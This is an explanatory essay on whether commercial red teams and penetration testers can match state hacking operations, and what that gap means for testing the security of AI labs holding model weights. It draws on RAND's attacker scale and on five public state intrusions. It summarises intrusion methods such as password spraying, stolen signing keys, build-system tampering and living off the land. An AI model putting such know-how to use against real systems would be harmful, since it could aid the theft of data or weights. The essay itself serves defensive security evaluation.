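# Can commercial red teams match state hackers, and what does the gap mean for tests of AI lab security?

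## Who tests, who attacks, and how the gap is measured

Companies and governments pay security firms to attack their computer systems so that they can fix weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. Some of these testers learned the work at state agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), where they broke into foreign networks. The developers of the most advanced AI models also buy these tests, and they hold files that foreign governments have good reason to steal. If the testers fail to get in, would a government's hackers also fail?

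### Kinds of test

Suppose a company of 500 people trains AI models, sells access to them over the internet, and keeps its most valuable files on servers it rents from a cloud provider.

An auditor checks whether a company follows its written rules, without attacking its systems. If those rules require two people to approve any copying of the files, the auditor first checks that the rule exists, then interviews the staff who apply it and reads a sample of the logs to see whether they followed it.

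A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report genuine flaws in systems the company has listed as open to probing. Anywhere from zero to hundreds of people may look. Because they are paid per flaw, they have little reason to spend four months trying to get from one flaw to the files.

A penetration test has a named target and an end date. For example, two testers might get two weeks to test the web portal where customers manage their accounts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs a scheme for such tests, and its *CHECK penetration testing* defines the method as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The definition does not specify which adversary, though the choice matters a great deal. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a British government guide, distinguishes penetration testing from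 a vulnerability assessment, which looks for potential weaknesses without showing how easily an attacker could use them.

A red team is given a goal rather than a particular system to test. The company's head of security asks the testers to copy the valuable files, or a harmless marker stored beside them, and tells almost none of the defenders. The testers might send an engineer a convincing email, take over her laptop, and work from there through the internal network for weeks. The US government's definition, in the *red team* entry published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a group that emulates a potential adversary's "attack or exploitation capabilities" to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* calls the defenders the blue team and has them face the attacks over a significant period and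 under set rules. *What is Red Teaming?*, by the security vendor Rapid7, describes a simulated attack that goes on "for as long as it takes", although real contracts have an end date and a price.

Penetration testers and red teams work under rules of engagement, the written terms that set out what they may attack, how, and when they must stop.

### State units

A state offensive cyber unit is a government body, or a contractor working for one, that breaks into foreign systems under state authority. The best-known American example is the NSA's Tailored Access Operations, since renamed. The NSA mainly does signals intelligence, which means gathering information from intercepted communications and foreign computers. Britain's counterpart to the NSA, GCHQ, includes the National Cyber Security Centre and runs the National Cyber Force jointly with the Ministry of Defence. Israel's Unit 8200 belongs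 to the army's intelligence branch and relies heavily on conscripts. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, mostly spies, while its military intelligence service, the GRU, has also carried out sabotage. China's Ministry of State Security combines foreign intelligence with domestic security and gives some of its hacking to private contractors.

Those contractors make it hard to separate private hackers cleanly from state hackers. A Chinese contractor has offices, salaries and customers, much like a testing firm in London or Tel Aviv, but its government wants the intrusion to happen and will not prosecute anyone for it.

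Public figures on the size of these efforts are patchy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, collects several. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents the *Washington Post* described in 2013. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A 2023 statement by the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These figures measure national programmes, but a company needs to know what a single operation against it might look like.

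### Why labs are a target, and why they test

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a trained model is much cheaper, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) by RAND's estimate. A thief avoids the training cost and only has to work out the model's architecture and pay to run it.

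The thief also escapes the developer's controls. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's first author, explained that the company can no longer monitor what users ask and that further training can remove the refusals it built in. Rodriguez raised the objection that the next generation soon overtakes a stolen model. Nevo thought this would matter somewhat to a government in an economic race, although the theft might still save it years. He thought it would not matter to someone who wants to use a dangerous capability that the stolen model already has.

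Stealing a model may also become more valuable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, treats a lab close to automating its own AI research as a primary case. Such a lab would earn more and more from using its model internally, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it.

Weights fill terabytes, and a file that large is hard to move unnoticed, which is part of why RAND thought them easier to protect than a model's architecture. Research ideas are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that someone can reveal a valuable technique in a conversation.

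Labs have their security tested partly for these commercial reasons and partly because they have made promises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework describes how a company will manage risks as its models improve, and most such initiatives are voluntary. In many frameworks, a model's capabilities determine which attackers the company should protect it from, but outsiders cannot tell from reading the framework whether the company does so. Gekker and colleagues argue that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify compliance, and they propose combining red teams, penetration tests, code reviews and outside audits. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells such services to AI labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations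 could enlarge the firm's market.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenders

RAND built a common scale for describing how strong an attack a lab can withstand, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Later work on lab security has adopted the scale, which has five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The figures below come from the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

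| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
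| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (or an insider with access and far fewer resources) | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
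| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access from decades of work, legal cover, interception | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The OC classes describe operations rather than the groups that run them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they give the highest priority. The same agency can therefore run operations in both classes, so whether a red team could match the NSA depends on which NSA operation is meant. Gekker and colleagues judge that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5, but they make no such blanket claim about OC4.

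The budget column covers only the specific operation, and the infrastructure in the next column already exists when the operation begins. At OC4 the budget works out to $100,000 per person for the year, which would leave little after salaries, so much of the operation's strength must come from what the agency built earlier. RAND notes that state attackers in general spend far less on reusing a capability than on developing it. A private team with $10 million would not start with the same infrastructure and capabilities.

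Each class of attack has a matching security level for the defender. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs. At SL2 it can likely thwart most opportunistic professionals, at SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading state institutions. The wording for SL5 is more guarded. Such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

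RAND also listed the tests it would expect at each level. Internal reviews are enough for SL1. SL2 adds mandatory external reviews and a bug bounty. At SL3 the company should have continuous penetration testing, attempts to break into its buildings, and an elite external red team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. RAND offers these lists as benchmarks and says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a lab that has done everything on the SL3 list has not necessarily shown that it would stop an OC3 attack.

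RAND acknowledges that using one scale has drawbacks. Attackers differ in money, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and existing access, and the 2024 report deliberately combines all of these "into a single scale" so that people can make rough comparisons. The result looks strangest in OC3, which groups a ten-person criminal gang that has money but no access with a senior researcher who has a grudge and access but no money, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The experts RAND interviewed also agreed much more about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter most for a comparison with states.

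Hired testers don't fit neatly into one level of the scale. A team of ten former intelligence officers with three months and $1 million is an OC3 operation by headcount, time and budget, but its expertise may be closer to OC4. It lacks the legal cover and intercepted communications of an OC4 operation, and unlike a criminal gang, it must stay within the limits of a contract.

### What the capability gap is

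Because of that mismatch, it helps to define the gap without reference to a class. The capability gap is the difference between what a state's operation and a commissioned test can achieve against the same target, with the defences it has on a given date, when both have the same goal, such as copying the weights without setting off an alarm. This can be expressed as a difference in probabilities. If the state would succeed eight times in ten and the testers three times in ten, the gap is 50 percentage points. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, but RAND reasons in a similar way when it scores techniques by the likelihood that a single operation could carry them out against an average technology company.

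Under this definition, the skill of individual hackers is only one component. An NSA operator who leaves to join a testing firm keeps her skills, but her next operation will be weaker because she no longer has the agency's tools, intercepts or legal authority.

The size of the gap also depends on the target. There is no gap if red teams and state hackers could both get in, as when a company leaves an administrator's password on a public web page, or if neither could, as might be true of a machine with no network connection in a guarded vault. The gap appears at companies that have fixed the easy mistakes but still rely on people, suppliers and internet connections, and a well-run AI lab is probably in that range. A state can also try repeatedly, while a commissioned test is usually one attempt. RAND notes that when many operations of a class are likely, the chance that one of them succeeds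 is higher than the chance for any single attempt.

State hackers and commercial testers differ partly in their exploits, which are working methods of abusing a software flaw. A state may hold exploits for zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Testers can always try n-days, flaws that are public but still unfixed on the target. The two groups also differ in time and money, as the table shows, and in legal freedom. A tester who steps outside the rules of engagement may be committing a crime, while a state operator has a government's permission to break another country's law. States also have forms of access that no client can grant, such as intercepted communications or bribed employees.

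Testers who want to imitate a particular state have to know how it works. Private firms get their threat intelligence from customers' systems and from investigations, so they learn mostly about operations that somebody caught. A large operation also needs several professions at once, so individual skill is not enough, and a former operator may not be free to use everything she knows. AI tools could narrow the gap by giving a small firm skills that it could not otherwise afford, or widen it by doing more for the side that already has more money and computers.

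These parts can often substitute for one another, so they don't simply add up. An attacker can buy zero-days, and a state can also obtain them by law. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with any presence in China to report the vulnerabilities they find to the government, which then passes them to its offensive units. Access can make an exploit unnecessary, since someone with a valid password doesn't need to break the login page. Testers also use access this way. In an assumed-breach test, they start from a foothold the client gives them, such as an employee's laptop and login. This replaces an entry the testers could not have made themselves, but the defenders get no practice in detecting the zero-day or bribe that would have made it possible.

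## State breaches of heavily defended technology companies

Some well-defended companies have described how state hackers broke in, and their accounts provide some evidence on whether a state needs a zero-day or a bribe to do so. Five intrusions between 2009 and 2025 are especially useful. The victims included Google, Microsoft and companies that sell security products, and all of them had enough people who understood the threat. The question in each case is which steps a commercial red team could have taken under contract, assuming a skilled team with a few months at most and written permission from the victim. The permission limits the testers as much as their skill does, since a company can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on those of its suppliers or customers.

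### Operation Aurora (2009 to 2010)

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an intruder in its corporate network, and it disclosed the attack a month later. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the attack came from China, and the intruders stole intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies in industries from finance to chemicals. Google believed one of their main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They seem to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but no message text. The day after Google's disclosure, Villeneuve (2010) noted in *Google’s New Approach* that the Chinese government's role was still unclear.

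Google did not say in its announcement how the attackers got in or how long they had access. Esler (2010), in *Google's response to being attacked by China*, attributed the hacks to targeted phishing, meaning emails written to fool a particular person. Esler was commenting the day after the announcement, and Google itself had mentioned phishing only in connection with separate break-ins to individual users' accounts.

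The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives some indication of what the intruders wanted. The board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, interviewed Google and other companies. It reported that the group thought to be behind Aurora had looked for the source code of login systems and for the particular engineers who worked on it. The group also sought to learn where companies kept the keys used for their login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. An attacker with such a key may not need anyone's password.

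A red team working for Google could have attempted most of this. Testers often phish employees, and finding the login code and the keys is a sensible goal for a test. If the real attackers used a zero-day, testers without one could have started from an assumed breach of an employee's machine. Google could also have set up dummy Gmail accounts to stand in for the activists'.

Google could not have given a commercial red team twenty other companies to attack. Intruders who attack that many companies need only some of them to be weak, and can use what they learn about one company's login system against the next.

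### SolarWinds (2019 to 2020)

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. The attackers used the company mainly as a way into its customers. They went through the build environment, the machines that turn programmers' code into the finished product. Code added there reaches the product without appearing in the files that programmers read and check. SolarWinds found that the attackers had not modified any of its source code repositories, according to SC Media's *SolarWinds shares more information on cyberattack impact initial access vector*.

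The company said the attackers may have exploited an unknown flaw in another firm's product, tricked an employee, or guessed passwords by brute force, but it did not settle on one explanation, as SC Media also reported. Ordinary testers could use the last two methods, but the first would have needed a zero-day.

The intruders then moved slowly. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, dated their earliest activity to January 2019, eight months earlier than previously believed, according to an article circulated in McNeil's *SolarWinds CEO* (2021). TechTarget reported that they had access to internal systems for nine months before making a test run on Orion. They inserted the working version of their code on 20 February 2020, according to findings by New York's financial regulator that appear in the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. Customers received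 it between March and June.

Up to 18,000 customers could have downloaded the malicious updates. According to Palo Alto Networks, another security company, the hidden code sent the attackers information identifying the organisation it had landed in, and the attackers chose which ones to pursue. SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* estimated from a sample of network data that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers. SecurityWeek reported that the US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. On either count, the attackers pursued fewer than 1% of the organisations that might have received their code.

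The SolarWinds attackers' targets included FireEye, a security company that investigates breaches. According to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told a Senate committee that the attackers had spent several months in the company's network but were not active every day. He said they might work for three hours, leave for a week and come back for a couple more hours. Among other things, they stole the tools that FireEye's own red teams used.

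FireEye discovered the intrusion because the hackers registered a phone to an employee's account. It told the House of Representatives that an alert in late November 2020 showed a second phone set up to receive the employee's login codes. Employees routinely register new phones when a popular model comes out, and the alert had the lowest severity rating. But when FireEye asked the employee, he said he had not registered a new phone, as Mandia recalled in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. More than 100 staff then worked on the case almost around the clock, and on 12 December FireEye told SolarWinds about the malicious code in its product. At a hearing covered by The Washington Times (2021), Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the intelligence committee, complained that the country's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity effort had not detected the intrusion.

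Microsoft was another victim. The hackers read its source code for authenticating users, according to *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack* (Lincoln Daily News, 2021). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought they might have used up to a dozen ways into victims' networks over the year. In *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also treated Orion as only one of the entry routes. The American and British governments attributed the campaign to Russia on 15 April 2021 (Ashdown, 2021).

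How much of this attack a red team could have reproduced depends on who hired it. SolarWinds could have asked testers to reach the build environment and add a harmless marker to a version of Orion that nobody outside the company would install. That would have covered the technical core of the attack. But testers with three months would have had to move much faster than the attackers, who spent nine months inside before their first trial, and intruders who hurry are easier to detect. The testers also could not have sent the altered update to any customer.

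Testers hired by FireEye would have had no right to attack SolarWinds. They could have used an assumed breach, starting from FireEye's own Orion server as though a malicious update had already arrived. Most of what the hackers did after the update was much closer to a red team's normal work. Palo Alto Networks blocked an attempt to run Cobalt Strike, a commercial product made for red teams, on one of its own Orion servers. Registering a second phone on someone's account doesn't need secret technology either, and a red team that tried it at FireEye would have tested the alert that exposed the Russians.

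Such a test could not have measured the chance that the bad update would arrive. FireEye itself may have had no weakness that would have let the attackers in. It trusted a supplier, as 18,000 other organisations did, and the attackers needed to breach that supplier only once.

### Storm-0558 (2023)

When a user logs in to Microsoft's cloud email service, an identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks this signature instead of asking for a password each time the user opens a message. Anyone who holds the key can create valid tokens for other users without knowing their passwords.

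In May 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 was using a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login tokens for email accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group got into mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, and kept its access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, shortly before the secretary of state was due in Beijing.

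The key should not have worked, for two reasons. First, Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but that year the company stopped replacing such keys altogether because the manual process had contributed to a large outage. It had no system to warn staff how old the active keys were. Second, the key was meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had started to list its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that distinguished them, so the mail servers of companies and governments accepted tokens signed with either.

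Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including ones involving an insider or a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and was still investigating nine months later. In September 2023 it had said publicly that the key probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised it had no such dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

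Microsoft's best guess is that the key theft was linked to an earlier intrusion. In 2020 Microsoft bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks. Storm-0558 had probably already compromised the laptop of one of the company's engineers. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and in 2021 the group captured a login token from the laptop and used it to enter Microsoft's network, where it looked for documents about identity systems. No direct evidence connects this intrusion with the stolen key.

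The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the breach. It had paid for a premium licence that logged every access to mailbox items, and its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag applications that accessed mailboxes in unusual ways. The rule had raised false alarms before, but when it fired on 16 June 2023, the analysts investigated and called Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and it took ten days to find the forged tokens. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, which did not help the investigation.

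CISA then tried to repeat the attack, which makes this the only one of the five cases with something like an experiment on the question. CISA did not have the key, so it could not forge a token. It generated tokens by logging in normally and used them to pull email out through the same interface as the attackers. When investigators later examined the attackers' tools, they confirmed that CISA had matched everything except the forgery. CISA also concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log that State had used, so anyone with that log could catch a repeat.

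A red team hired by the State Department would have faced roughly the same limits as CISA. It could have tested whether analysts noticed strange access to mailboxes, but it could not have gained that access in the same way, because the key belonged to Microsoft and State could not have authorised a search for it.

Microsoft could have handed testers the laptop of the engineer from the acquired company and told them to look for signing keys, or given them a consumer key created for the test and let them discover that business mail accepted it. It is impossible to judge whether they would have found a route to the real key, because the hackers' route is unknown. If an operational error left the key on an ordinary corporate machine, as Microsoft suspects, a good team might have found it.

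Testers can find the weakness an attack used without reproducing the attack. An outside reviewer with access to Microsoft's designs could have asked when it last changed its keys. The Board called the intrusion preventable, partly because other cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or exposed it. After Aurora, Google had rebuilt its identity system to keep a record, where possible, of every token it issues, so a forged token would have no matching record. Google's investigators linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, so the attackers who obtained Microsoft's key had been studying login systems for more than a decade.

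### Midnight Blizzard (2023 to 2024)

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for hackers from the SVR, the Russian intelligence service that the White House blamed for the SolarWinds hack. In late November 2023 they broke into Microsoft again, this time by guessing a password.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the hackers used password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. They kept to a small number of accounts and attempts to avoid triggering lockouts, and they sent their traffic through residential proxies so that it seemed to come from ordinary home internet connections. One guess worked on an old account in a test environment, which had no multifactor authentication.

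Through the test account, the hackers reached an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the old application to grant the new ones a role with access to mailboxes across the company. This let them read email without logging in as the mailbox owners.

The hackers read the mail of senior executives and of staff in the security and legal departments. According to Microsoft (2024), they were at first looking for what the company knew about them. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January, six or seven weeks after it began. Its investigators traced the intrusion in logs of mailbox activity, helped by their long familiarity with the group. The source IP addresses were of little use because the proxies changed them so often.

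In January Microsoft had no evidence that the hackers had reached any source code, but by March it had found that they were using passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to get into code repositories and internal systems (Microsoft, 2024). Some of those secrets belonged to customers. The hackers had also increased some of their password spraying as much as tenfold in February. The stolen emails included correspondence with US government agencies, and CISA's *Mitigating the Significant Risk from Nation-State Compromise of Microsoft Corporate Email System* (2024) ordered the affected agencies to work out what they had sent and reset any exposed credentials.

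A competent red team hired by Microsoft could have done nearly all of this. The testers would have needed patience, a reasonable knowledge of Microsoft's cloud and a supply of internet addresses. Microsoft stated that the attack did not exploit a vulnerability in its products, so they would not have needed a zero-day to reach the executives' mail. They could not have gone on to use the customers' secrets, since trying a government agency's password on its own systems requires the agency's permission.

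A penetration test of a named list of systems would probably have missed the account, because a forgotten account would not have been on the list. A red team told to reach the chief executive's inbox by any route would have had a better chance, but it would still have had to find one neglected account in a very large company. Unlike a hired red team, the SVR had no contract end date, so it could keep guessing until something worked.

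### F5 (2025)

F5 makes BIG-IP, which many large organisations place in front of their applications to manage and protect traffic. On 9 August 2025, F5 discovered intruders in its systems. It announced the breach on 15 October in a filing with the US financial regulator. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) summarises the filing. F5 attributed the breach to a state, which it did not name, and described the access as long-term and persistent. It did not disclose how or when the intruders got in.

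The intruders took files from F5's BIG-IP development environment and its engineers' knowledge-management platforms. The files contained some of the source code and notes on vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet made public, according to the company's statement in *F5 Breach* (Underhill, 2025). The intruders also took configuration details for some customers. The breach might have become a supply-chain attack like SolarWinds, but outside investigators saw no sign that the intruders had tampered with the code or the build process, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 security incident BIG-IP source code theft spurs urgent actions*. The law firm's alert attributes the breach to a China-based espionage group.

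A CISA directive gave civilian agencies one week from the announcement to install F5's updates on affected products, according to Daily Security Review's *F5 Admits Hackers Stole BIG-IP Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities* (2025). The short deadline makes sense because someone who holds both the source code and the maker's own list of unfixed flaws has a head start on writing exploits against every organisation that uses the product.

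Of the five cases, the F5 breach looks most like a theft from an AI lab, because the intruders targeted engineers' files and notes, and a lab keeps its research in similar places. A red team inside F5's network could have searched the same platforms, copied a few marked files, and tested whether anyone noticed an unusual download. Nobody outside F5 and its investigators can judge whether a red team could have got in the same way. A contract lasting a few weeks also could not have tested the intruders' long stay in the network or the later use of flaws in F5's products against its customers.

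None of the victims in these five cases described losing anywhere near as much data as a model's weights contain, so the cases are poor evidence of how a state would move stolen weights out of a lab, or of how well a red team could imitate that step.

### Breaches that nobody found

All of these breaches were found and disclosed, but several nearly escaped detection. If FireEye's staff had assumed that their colleague had bought a new phone, or if the State Department had chosen a cheaper licence, the intrusions would have lasted longer and perhaps never become public. Operations that were never detected are missing from the record, and they are probably the ones a red team would find hardest to match. The record is also biased in the other direction, because these cases are famous for their size or their victims, and no review board investigates when a state quietly guesses a password at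 a less prominent company.

The victims' accounts also changed as they learned more. SolarWinds later dated the start of its breach eight months earlier than it first had, and Microsoft had to revise its public statements about both Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard. F5's account is the newest and could still change.

Of the five intrusions, only Midnight Blizzard has a public account that covers every step from entry to theft, and it is also the easiest to reproduce. These two facts may be related, because investigators can reconstruct attacks that use ordinary accounts and leave ordinary logs, and testers can copy them. The cases show that simple methods can be enough against a company as large as Microsoft. How often they are enough can't be estimated from these cases, because the public accounts of the other four leave out either the entry or the theft of the key, where a state's special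 advantages would be most likely to show.

| Case | Entry method | Time inside | Could a red team reproduce it under contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, Google | Not disclosed by Google; an early commentator blamed targeted phishing | Not disclosed; detected in mid-December 2009 | Mostly, at Google alone; not the campaign against twenty other companies |
| SolarWinds | Unsettled at SolarWinds itself; at many victims, including FireEye, a malicious Orion update | Nearly two years at SolarWinds, several months at FireEye | Partly: the build system for SolarWinds, the later steps for a customer; not the route from supplier to customers |
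| Storm-0558, Microsoft and its customers | Forged tokens signed with a stolen key; theft of the key unexplained | At least six weeks in some mailboxes | Partly: the email theft, as CISA showed; not the forgery without a key from Microsoft |
| Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft | Password spraying of a test account without multifactor authentication | Six or seven weeks before detection | Yes, up to the use of customers' secrets |
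| F5 | Not disclosed | "Long-term"; no start date disclosed | Search and copying of files, yes; entry unknown; long stay and use against customers, no |

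## Ordinary techniques or exotic ones

Russia's SVR got into the mailboxes of Microsoft's executives by guessing a password, a technique any competent tester can use. This suggests that the capability gap might matter very little. The head of a state hacking unit and several counts of known intrusions indicate that states mostly break in by ordinary means, such as deceptive emails, stolen logins and n-days (published but unpatched flaws). Testers have the same means, so if good testers fail to get in, a state would probably fail too.

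### The NSA's chief hacker on his own methods

Rob Joyce became head of the NSA's Tailored Access Operations in 2013. In January 2016 he gave a rare public talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), on how companies could make his unit's work harder. He said that zero-days were "not that common" in state operations. Against big corporate networks, "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day", according to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). The usual routes were malicious attachments, attacks through websites, removable media such as USB sticks, and n-days. Simple mistakes, such as administrators' passwords left in scripts, then helped his hackers. They had sometimes run a penetration test, reported the flaws, and found the same flaws when they returned two years later. Fortune (2016) quoted his advice not to assume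 that any crack is too small for an attacker to exploit.

Joyce knew what his unit did, unlike almost everyone else who discusses the subject in public. But security experts were pressing the NSA to report software flaws to their makers, which gave the agency a reason to play down how much it relied on those flaws. In *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, Schneier thought the most important question about the talk was why the agency had Joyce give it. Later that year, in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2016), he summed up the NSA's position as a claim that it doesn't rely on zero-days "very much, anyway".

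Even at face value, Joyce's remark is fairly narrow. He limited it to big corporate networks, and he described persistence as the substitute for a zero-day: "We'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in." A tester on a short contract doesn't have time to do that.

Two weeks later, a penetration tester made much the same point in *We're Just Like the NSA, and Nothing Like Them* (Sweaney, 2016). Sweaney wrote that clients often ask which secret techniques his firm will use, but his team usually gets in by chaining together common flaws that the client didn't know about. His work resembled Joyce's in that respect, but he could not attack employees' personal email or home networks, and no private company could match the US government's budget. The NSA could also wait for a hole that opened briefly during maintenance, while most penetration tests last a few weeks at most. He recommended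 that clients share some information and access with their testers, who can then simulate such an opening. His firm sells this kind of test, but he was also telling potential customers what it could not do.

### Counting how states get in

Raymond Hagen, an adviser at Norway's digitalisation agency, classified 60 campaigns that were under way between January 2024 and July 2025, all by states or similarly capable groups. He published the results as *Racing the Patch* (Hagen) in the Journal of Information Warfare. *The APT Paradox* (Hagen), a conference paper, gives the main counts.

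| How the attackers first got in | Campaigns | Share of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking a person) | 24 | 40% |
| Attacks on websites and network equipment | 13 | 21.7% |
| N-days | 8 | 13.3% |
| Supply chain | 6 | 10% |
| Zero-days | 5 | 8.3% |

The numbers are small. If two of the eight N-day campaigns had started before the flaw became public, zero-days would lead by seven to six. Even if the 60 campaigns were a random sample of state operations, which they are not, five zero-day cases would be compatible with a true share from about 4% to 18%. The categories also overlap. With two smaller categories that Hagen mentions in the text, the counts add up to 63 for the 60 campaigns. Many of the 13 attacks on websites and network equipment used recently disclosed flaws, so they resemble N-days closely.

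Russia, China, North Korea and Iran account for 57 of the campaigns. Hagen warns that operations by the United States and its close allies may be missing, so we can't use his count to check whether Joyce was right about the NSA.

It also covers only the first foothold. A campaign that starts with a deceptive email and then exploits a software flaw counts as social engineering. This combination is common. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) examined more than 500 public reports on campaigns from 2008 to 2020 and found that, of the 252 campaigns that used emails aimed at particular people, 122 also exploited at least one flaw. An operation that starts with an ordinary technique may therefore still need exotic ones later. If operations had five stages, each with an independent 8% chance of needing something exotic, about a third of them would need it at some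 point.

The older and larger dataset broadly agrees with Hagen's on zero-days. Of its 352 campaigns, 162 exploited a software flaw, and 119 of those used only flaws already in the public US vulnerability database. The other 43, or 12% of all 352, used at least one unpublished flaw.

Hagen also reports that intruders living off the land went undetected for 156 days, compared with 42 days for zero-day attacks. If that holds generally, quiet use of a company's own tools is harder to catch than an exotic exploit, and testers can practise using those tools. But only three of the 60 campaigns began by living off the land and five began with a zero-day, so if Hagen sorted them by entry method, the comparison covers only eight campaigns.

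Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, has data on many more cases, but they include attacks by criminals as well as states. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers investigations from 2025. Mandiant classed 16% of the groups it observed that year as espionage and 41% as financially motivated. Among intrusions where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, 32% began with exploits of software flaws, 11% with phone calls that tricked employees, 10% with footholds left by a different attacker and 9% with stolen credentials. Email phishing had fallen to 6%, from 22% in 2022. Cisco Talos (2026), another incident-response team, found that phishing was the most common way in during early 2026, so the ranking depends on which company's customers are counted.

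Mandiant's 32% combines N-days and zero-days, and the same flaw can be used as both. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before SAP released a patch in April 2025. Another six used it afterwards, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups, so states use old flaws as well. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 all started as zero-days. An extortion group appears to have used one of them before a patch existed, so some criminals can get zero-days.

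The argument's second premise, that testers have the same ordinary means as states, is largely true of tools. Hagen found the red-team product Cobalt Strike in operations by several states. But testers may be unable to use some ordinary techniques. Of the intrusions whose entry Mandiant could identify, 10% came through another attacker's foothold, 6% through insiders and 5% through a third party such as a supplier, about a fifth in total. None of these routes needs secret technology, yet a company's own testers can usually imitate them only by starting from an assumed breach.

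### Operations missing from the counts

Like the five company cases, these counts leave out operations that nobody detected. They also leave out those that a government detected and kept secret. RAND reported that many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Only six of the 32 interviewees were government national security staff, and outsiders can't check what they said, but they are among the few people who can compare the public record with a classified one.

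Suppose states carry out 100 operations, 60 by ordinary means and 40 by exotic ones. If half of the ordinary operations eventually become public, but only one in twenty of the exotic ones does, the public record will contain 30 ordinary operations and two exotic ones. A researcher who counted these perfectly would conclude that states use exotic methods about 6% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

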